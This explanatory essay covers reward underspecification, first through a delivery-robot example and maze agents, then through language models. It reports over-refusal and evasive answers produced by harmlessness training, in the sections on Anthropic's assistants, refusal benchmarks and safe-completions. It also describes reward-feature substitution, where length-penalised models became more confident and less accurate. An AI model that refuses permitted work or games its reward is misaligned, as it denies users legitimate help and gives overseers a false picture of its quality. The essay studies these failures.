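One proposed remedy is to choose training mazes by regret, the difference between the best possible return in a maze and the return the agent gets there. An automated adversary searches for high-regret mazes, so the agent trains more often on mazes where the substitute goal fails. The strongest version, which computed the best possible return exactly, worked in all three tasks even when only one maze in 100,000 separated the substitute goal from the intended one. A version that had to estimate the best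 return did worse than ordinary training in the most complex task.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in the mazes that matter. With a penalty of 0.0005 per step, the wall-follower's regret in the altered yard is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04, and the adversary can find that yard. With a collision-only reward, the best possible return and the wall-follower's return are both 0 in every yard, so regret is always zero and the adversary can't use it to find the altered yard.

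Behaviour that the reward never constrained can still be predictable. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape, then tested them in mazes with 276 different pairs of objects. For each agent trained without distracting objects, they gave every object a score. In about 90% of cases, the scores correctly predicted which object of an unseen pair the agent would reach more often. Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. In a similar test by Langosco and colleagues, agents had followed colour rather than shape 89% of the time, so the results don't support a general rule about which feature a network will learn to follow.

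What some agents learned about a first goal still affected their choices after they had learned a second. Similarly, a delivery robot trained first in walled corridors might keep following walls after more training in open yards. However, Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed, so they can't say how much of an individual agent's behaviour was due to its training history and how much to chance.

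### Training the robot several times

The most direct way to measure the role of chance is to repeat the training with different seeds and compare the resulting policies on qualities that the reward leaves out. Suppose the firm trains five robots with a charge of 0.0005 per step. It then sends each on 1,000 trips in the training yard and 100 trips in a yard with the wall moved:

| Seed | Collisions | Average steps | Hard brakes per trip | Deliveries out of 100, wall moved |
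|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 0.4 | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 | 6.1 | 100 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 20 | 2.8 | 99 |
| 5 | 0 | 20 | 0.6 | 100 |

All five robots have the same return, but their hard braking varies by a factor of 15, so the reward doesn't determine it. Seed 3 looks normal in the training yard but never delivers in the new one. The average of 79.8 deliveries doesn't describe any of the robots, so the designer should look at each seed separately. D'Amour and colleagues also check that such differences are too large to be noise. Chance could explain seed 4's one undelivered parcel but not seed 3's hundred.

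It is easy to miss a problem with five seeds. If one training run in ten produces a wall-follower, five runs have a 59% chance of containing none (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59), and 29 runs are needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Even if all five robots had delivered in the new yard, the true share of wall-followers could plausibly have been as high as 45%.

Some behaviour is much rarer. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 maze agents. They trained 100 to reach a yellow line on a black background, then made them choose between a red line and a green one. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Screens make yellow by mixing red and green light, so a network can detect a yellow line through either colour channel. Of another 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly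 favoured a white gem over a yellow line while still navigating well. A designer would need about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance of catching a behaviour that occurs once in 500 runs. That is feasible for mazes that take 40 minutes to learn, but hardly for a driving policy that trains for days.

Disagreement between seeds shows that the reward leaves a quality open, but robots trained from different seeds can agree and still have learned the wrong thing. The CoinRun agents ran past the coin whichever seed Langosco and colleagues used, because every run had the same bias towards the easier solution. The linear controllers that Razin and colleagues started from zero would likewise all have ignored the second axis. D'Amour and colleagues call their own seed comparisons a conservative indicator because changing the seed reaches only some of the models that would score equally well.

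The extra policies can also be combined. Gross and colleagues report that an ensemble of policies that behaved identically in training was more robust to changed conditions than single policies were.

### Searching for equally good alternatives

Repeated training shows what a procedure tends to produce. A designer can also search deliberately for everything the reward would allow. Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025), in *Trajectory First*, use a standard formulation of this search, which trains several policies at once to

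maximise diversity, subject to J(π) ≥ αv* for every policy π

where J(π) is a policy's return, v* is the best possible return and α is a fraction such as 0.9. The designer chooses which features to compare, such as the places a robot visits. Diversity is then the average squared distance between each policy's features and those of its nearest neighbour.

Requiring a fraction α of the best return works for positive rewards but not for penalties. With a penalty of 0.0005 per step, the delivery robot's best return is −0.01, and 90% of that is −0.009, which is higher than any policy can reach. A fixed allowance below the best return works better. With an allowance of 0.001, a search under the collision-only reward could find waiting, circling, the detour, and any mixture that takes the direct route on up to 10% of trips. A designer who saw waiting among the results before training the real robot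 would know that the reward needed another term.

Finding a bad alternative proves that the reward permits it, but doesn't show how likely ordinary training is to produce it. Failing to find one proves much less, because the search may have missed it. Braun and colleagues report that existing methods explore too little in difficult tasks such as handling objects, so policies meant to be diverse can all end up doing the task the same way. Their method first searches over whole movements, represented as smooth curves, and then trains policies starting from the varied movements it finds. In four robot tasks, including steering a rod through a maze without touching the sides, it found more varied solutions than the comparison methods and performed equally well.

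The choice of features and surroundings also limits the search. In the original yard, the wall-follower and the robot that heads for the door visit the same places, so the distance between their behaviors is zero. The search can separate them only if it includes yards where the wall has moved.

### Nudging the reward

When several actions tie, a small change to the reward can abruptly change the best policy, so a designer can look for ties by changing the reward slightly and training again. If the designer adds a penalty of 0.0001 per step until arrival to the collision-only reward, the robot takes the detour and delivers every parcel. With a bonus of the same size instead, it waits and delivers nothing. It has no collisions in either case. Such a small change shouldn't decide whether a delivery robot delivers, and it does so here because delivering and waiting tied under the original reward.

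If the reward already includes a penalty of 0.0005, the robot takes the detour whether we add or subtract 0.0001. This is some evidence that the reward determines the robot's choice, at least while the detour is open.

The test can miss differences between robots. Both robots on the walled detour take 20 steps, so changing the penalty per step will not distinguish them. A very small change to the reward may have no effect because training is too imprecise to respond to it, and a large one alters the task. The designer also needs to train each version of the reward with several seeds, or a difference between two seeds could be mistaken for an effect of the change.

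GX-Chen and colleagues' method trains on many rewards together, which might reduce the number of runs. They prove that if several rewards are equally likely and each has a different single best action, their objective has one best policy, which chooses each of those actions equally often. But they designed the method to produce varied behaviour in tasks with a single decision, so using it to find ties in driving would be a new application.

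### Changing who else is on the road

A robot trained only with copies of itself may depend on habits they share. Suppose two delivery robots meet in a narrow corridor. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. One training run may produce robots that keep left and another may produce robots that keep right, and neither kind collides with its own copies. If five of ten runs produce robots that keep left and five produce robots that keep right, robots from 25 of the 45 possible pairs of runs will get in each other's way. Testing robots from different runs together takes little extra work, since the designer already has them.

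The test should also include other kinds of drivers, because the self-play policy in BehaviorBench collided eight times as often among rule-based cars as among copies of itself. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe a stricter standard, which scores a policy by its expected return under the worst of a set of possible conditions. In traffic, this would rank policies by their results among the drivers they handle worst. An average could hide those results if such drivers were rare in the test.

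If the robot collides often in one kind of traffic, and a competent driver could have avoided those collisions, it has a weakness there. A low collision rate in every kind of traffic is evidence only about the drivers in the test set. Once pedestrians learn that the robot always stops, they may start stepping out in front of it, and a simulator that treats their behaviour as fixed won't reproduce this change.

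### Looking inside the policy

All of these tests observe what a policy does, so they depend on someone choosing the right situations. *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (2026) proves lower bounds, under certain conditions, on the number of queries this kind of black-box audit needs. That number can grow quickly. For example, if a yard has 20 features, each present or absent, there are about a million possible yards. If a policy fails in only one of them, testing it in 10,000 different yards chosen at random has about a 1% chance of finding the failure.

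Reading the policy can be faster when it is simple enough. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained an agent to cross a small grid to a goal while avoiding lava. Its policy was a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the nearby squares. The tree showed that the agent hadn't learned the task in general, and tests confirmed that it got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. Further training on varied grids produced a new tree that solved them. The paper calls the original failure goal misgeneralisation, although an agent that gets stuck has arguably lost its competence rather than pursued a different goal.

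In the same way, an engineer reading a decision tree for the wall-following robot would see that it tests the distance to the left-hand wall but not the direction of the door, and could predict the failure before anyone moved the wall. Neural networks are much harder to read. Even the agents in Brown and Young's small mazes had 4.8 million parameters each.

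## Does the same gap appear in language models trained to avoid harm?

Language models can learn to refuse too much for nearly the same reason that the CARLA cars learned to stay parked. If the reward covers only harmlessness, a refusal gets as much reward as the most useful safe answer. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) points out that an assistant that answered every question with "I don't know" would be harmless and completely useless.

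In practice, the failure is usually milder than that of a car that stays parked. Language models can already answer questions before safety training, and developers normally reward helpfulness too. The trained models tend to explain how to bake bread but refuse to answer a chemistry question that sounds dangerous.

### A reward learned from comparisons

Developers first train a large network to predict text (pretraining), which gives it most of its knowledge and fluency. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, and a second network, called a preference model, learns to predict their choices. The first network then receives the preference model's score as its reward at the end of each response.

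In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied this method at the AI company Anthropic. They collected two sets of comparisons. In one, crowdworkers asked for help and chose the more helpful response. In the other, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into causing harm and marked the more harmful response.

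They then trained preference models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the mix from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. The model trained only on harmlessness did much worse than chance at picking the more helpful response.

The harmlessness-only preference model tended to rank the less helpful response higher, which is worse than scoring the two equally, as the collision-only reward does with waiting and the detour. This is probably because when someone asks for help with a bank robbery, the less harmful response is usually the less helpful one. A network trained only on such conversations can learn to score helpfulness itself as bad.

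Mixing the two kinds of data largely solved this problem, especially in large models. When Bai and colleagues raised the weight on harmlessness from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in their smallest preference model (13 million parameters) but by only 1.5% in the largest (52 billion). They suggest that larger models are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones. A model that can do this doesn't have to trade one goal against the other on every question.

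### What a capable starting point protects

The CARLA cars had to discover driving, but a pretrained language model needs only to keep answering. The formula for training with a reference policy shows when it would. Suppose a model initially answers 99% of questions usefully and refuses 1%, and further training rewards only harmlessness, with β = 0.1:

| Question | Harmlessness score lost by answering | Refusals before | Refusals after |
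|---|---|---|---|
| How to bake bread | 0 | 1% | 1% |
| Which cleaning products are dangerous to mix | 0.5 | 1% | 60% |
| How to get into a neighbour's wifi | 1 | 1% | 99.6% |

When answering and refusing earn the same reward, the model keeps answering as it did before. The second question comes from someone trying to stay safe, but it resembles a request for a poison, so an imperfect preference model might give an answer a lower score than a refusal. Refusals would then rise sharply even though the answer does no harm.

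Real training may give less protection than this. Bai and colleagues set β to only 0.001 and remark that the penalty may have been unnecessary. The divergence from the starting model typically stayed below 100, so the penalty came to less than 0.1. On their scale, a difference of 0.1 means people would prefer the higher-scoring of two responses about 52.5% of the time. With so weak a penalty, the helpfulness data and stopping training early probably kept the model useful.

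Anthropic's two papers from 2022 also include no direct counterpart to the collision-only cars. The researchers trained assistants on helpfulness alone and on helpfulness and harmlessness together, but not on harmlessness alone. The evasive assistants they describe were therefore trained with a reward that included helpfulness, but were still not helpful enough.

### Evasive answers

Early in the project, many of the assistants trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness.

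They attribute this to harmlessness being easier to learn. The model can probably score well on a harmful request just by recognising it and replying with something like "I can't answer that," but to score well on helpfulness it has to produce a good answer to each new question. Similarly, the robot could earn 200 points for reaching its target but hadn't yet found it.

The data made the problem worse because crowdworkers had marked the more harmful response at each turn, so their conversations contained few very good replies to harmful requests. Bai and colleagues wanted the assistant to explain what was wrong with the request and perhaps talk the person out of it, which they called "hostage negotiation". The model learned from the comparisons what to avoid, but little about what to do instead. As a partial remedy, Bai and colleagues trained on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

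*Constitutional AI*, published eight months later, made removing evasiveness one of its goals. The earlier assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, and it could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request. Bai and colleagues attributed this to crowdworkers rewarding evasive replies to harmful requests.

Their new method replaced the human judgements of harmlessness with a model's judgements, in two stages:

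- A helpful model answered prompts designed to provoke harm, criticised its own answer against a written principle, and rewrote it. The researchers trained a new model on the rewritten answers.
- That model produced pairs of responses, and another model judged which was less harmful according to a principle. A preference model learned from 182,831 of these judgements and from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and its score became the reward.

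One of the 16 principles was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. A flat refusal can lose under this principle even if it is harmless.

Bai and colleagues report that the resulting assistant was "virtually never evasive", but they support this with sample conversations rather than a measured rate. Crowdworkers also judged it less harmful than the earlier assistants at a given level of helpfulness. For this test, however, the researchers had told crowdworkers to prefer the more thoughtful response over the more evasive one when two were similarly harmless. This tie-breaker put the earlier assistants at a disadvantage, because they had learned from comparisons collected without this instruction.

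Too much training with the new method made the assistant overly harsh towards people who made harmful requests, or led it to add stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory replies seemed to help.

### Rewarding safe help

OpenAI later changed the reward itself. Its earlier training had rewarded a model for deciding correctly whether to comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how this could go wrong with OpenAI's o3. The model answered in full when asked in neutral engineering language for technical details of setting off fireworks, but gave a one-line refusal when asked for the same details more bluntly. It had learned to judge how the request sounded and paid too little attention to what its answer would reveal.

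Their replacement, safe-completion training, scores the answer. One network rates its safety s from 0 to 1 under OpenAI's content policy, another rates its helpfulness h from 0 to 1, and the reward is

r = h × s

Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal clearly or suggesting a safe alternative. Here is how the formula might rank four responses to a risky request, with invented scores:

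| Response | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with a safe alternative | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| General guidance with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

Multiplying helpfulness by safety solves the parked-car problem, because an unhelpful response earns almost no reward however safe it is. But the last row shows that this doesn't strictly limit harm. Yuan and colleagues say they aim to maximise helpfulness while strictly following the safety policy, yet a response with a minor violation can earn a higher reward if it is helpful enough. With these scores, the more detailed answer earns more whenever its safety rating is above two-thirds.

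The same formula would make the delivery robot reckless. If it earned 1 for delivering safely and 0 otherwise, waiting would score no better than crashing. With the detour blocked, it would take the direct route even if the chance of a collision were 99%. The formula suits a language model better because the model can nearly always say something both safe and somewhat useful, an option the robot lacks when every route is dangerous.

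### What safe-completion training changed

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe completions, and kept the rest of the training the same. They also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, and another model graded four responses to each.

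In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made answers safer when the user's intent was unclear and left safety about the same when the intent was clearly harmless or clearly malicious. Helpfulness rose by more than one point on a 1-to-4 scale for malicious prompts and slightly for the others.

That last gain is partly due to how the scale works. A bare refusal scores 1, and a reply that adds safety advice without helping with the task scores 2, so a model can gain a point on malicious prompts by explaining its refusals. The graders also rated helpfulness only for responses they had judged safe.

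Human reviewers provide a better check, since they didn't see OpenAI's policy or its scale. They compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour:

| Comparison | Share rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled: refusal training | 0.87 | 30% |
| Controlled: safe completions | 0.90 | 53% |
| Released: o3 | 0.85 | 32% |
| Released: GPT-5 Thinking | 0.90 | 56% |

The remaining comparisons of helpfulness were ties. In the controlled pair, the share of answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe also fell by a third with safe completions.

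On malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, however, the automatic graders found slightly more unsafe answers from the controlled safe-completion model. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably minor. We would expect the product formula to allow this kind of failure, but the experiment can't isolate the formula's effect because the two versions also learned from different examples before reinforcement learning began.

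The researchers used 620 prompts for dangerous biology, including harmless ones that looked risky. The controlled safe-completion model was as safe as the refusal-trained one and about half a point more helpful. For the released models, graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

Other researchers want to keep refusals but make them more helpful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) adjusts a model's internal activity while it writes, so that the model still declines a harmful request but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives.

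### Over-refusal in 2026

Measurements of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, depend heavily on which requests the testers choose. In Anthropic's own tests in late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests on sensitive topics. In *RefusalBench* (2026), an independent test of biology questions, two later models refused a far larger share of benign prompts, 91.7% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 41.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

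Those figures come from only 12 benign prompts, each tried five times, so they are weak evidence about biology questions in general. A refusal can also come from a separate filter around the model rather than from its training. Bai and colleagues tested one such filter in 2022, which flagged requests whose internal representation was far from that of ordinary helpful ones. Such a filter needs few or no harmful examples, but it can block a harmless request just because it is unusual.

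The rest of the *RefusalBench* results show why a refusal rate needs to be read alongside what the model refuses. Across all 180 trials, Opus 4.7 refused 97.2% and Sonnet 4.6 refused 80.6%. By subtraction, both refused all 120 trials outside the benign group, so they differed only on the harmless questions. DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large 3 and Amazon Nova Pro each refused at most one trial, so they almost never refused the riskier prompts either. Under one alternative framing of the prompts, though, Nova Pro's refusal rate rose to 86.7%.

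Developers' more recent reports are more favourable. In its July 2026 system card (a report on pre-release tests) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports a high rate of harmless responses and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. The two measures don't always improve together. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

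OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) claims that Astra does better than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 on both measures and adds fewer unnecessary or judgmental caveats. OpenAI built its tests of harmful requests around cases that its existing models had handled imperfectly, which gives a new model some advantage over the old ones. OpenAI also trained Astra so that it can refuse more readily when a user has been flagged as high-risk. Like the dispatcher lowering the delivery robot's charge per step near a school, this avoids imposing the strictest setting on everyone.

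A model can also respond in stages. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns about the purpose of a request earlier in a conversation than its predecessor. Asking about the purpose may let the model help a legitimate user it would otherwise have refused.

### When one correction creates another fault

Helpfulness is the most obvious term missing from a harmlessness reward, but after it is added, training may exploit a different weakness in the reward. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) study what happens when designers correct a reward for one unwanted feature at a time. For example, reward models often give long answers higher scores, so designers subtract points for length. The policy can then rely more on some other feature that the reward model scores highly.

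They tested this on a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. From the reward for each response they subtracted

λ × (number of tokens)/100

where tokens are the word fragments that a model writes, and λ was 0, 4 or 8. They trained four seeds at each setting. Between the lowest and highest settings, the results changed as follows:

| Measure | No length penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
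| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model's trivia accuracy fell and its confidence rose. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a designer who checked only that test and answer length would have called the correction a success. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, which suggests that the penalty was the cause.

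Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models tend to give higher scores to the confident tone that remains. This explains the rise in confidence better than it explains the loss of accuracy. Shorter answers also leave less room to work through a question, which may account for part of the 15-point fall in accuracy. The experiment covers one small model and one reward model, so the size of the effect could be quite different with others.

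They classify corrections by what happens to true quality and to the other unwanted features:

| True quality | Other unwanted features stay put | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can reliably tell success from substitution or overcorrection, even if the true quality of every response in the set is known. In the proof, four different starting policies receive the same corrected reward. Every score on the fixed set is identical for all four, but training produces a success, a success with a side effect, a substitution and an overcorrection. The outcome depends on which responses each policy comes to favour after training, and the fixed set doesn't contain this information.

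None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed had enough evidence to establish success. Five reduced true quality in at least one setting. For twelve of the other 25, researchers showed that the trained policy had improved but did not report whether other unwanted features had changed.

Their theorems concern corrections that make a reward rely less on an unwanted feature. Adding a missing quality is a different kind of change, but it also affects which policies score best. Suppose the delivery robot can brake gently at corners and arrive in 20 steps, or brake hard and arrive in 18. A collision-only reward scores both at 0, so which one the robot learns is left to chance. A penalty of 0.0005 per step changes the scores to −0.010 and −0.009. This fixes the missing deliveries, but it also makes hard braking score higher than gentle braking. If the designer then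 penalises hard braking, the robot may make up the time by passing closer to walls.

Changing the order in which a designer adds terms doesn't remove this problem, and neither does adding several at once. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing the policy that results from each change, using at least two different starting policies, and measuring features the change wasn't meant to affect. For language models, they suggest measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. For the delivery robot, the features might be deliveries, collisions, hard brakes and distance from walls. These measurements can only rule out substitution among the features measured, and averages can hide a change that badly affects a few responses.
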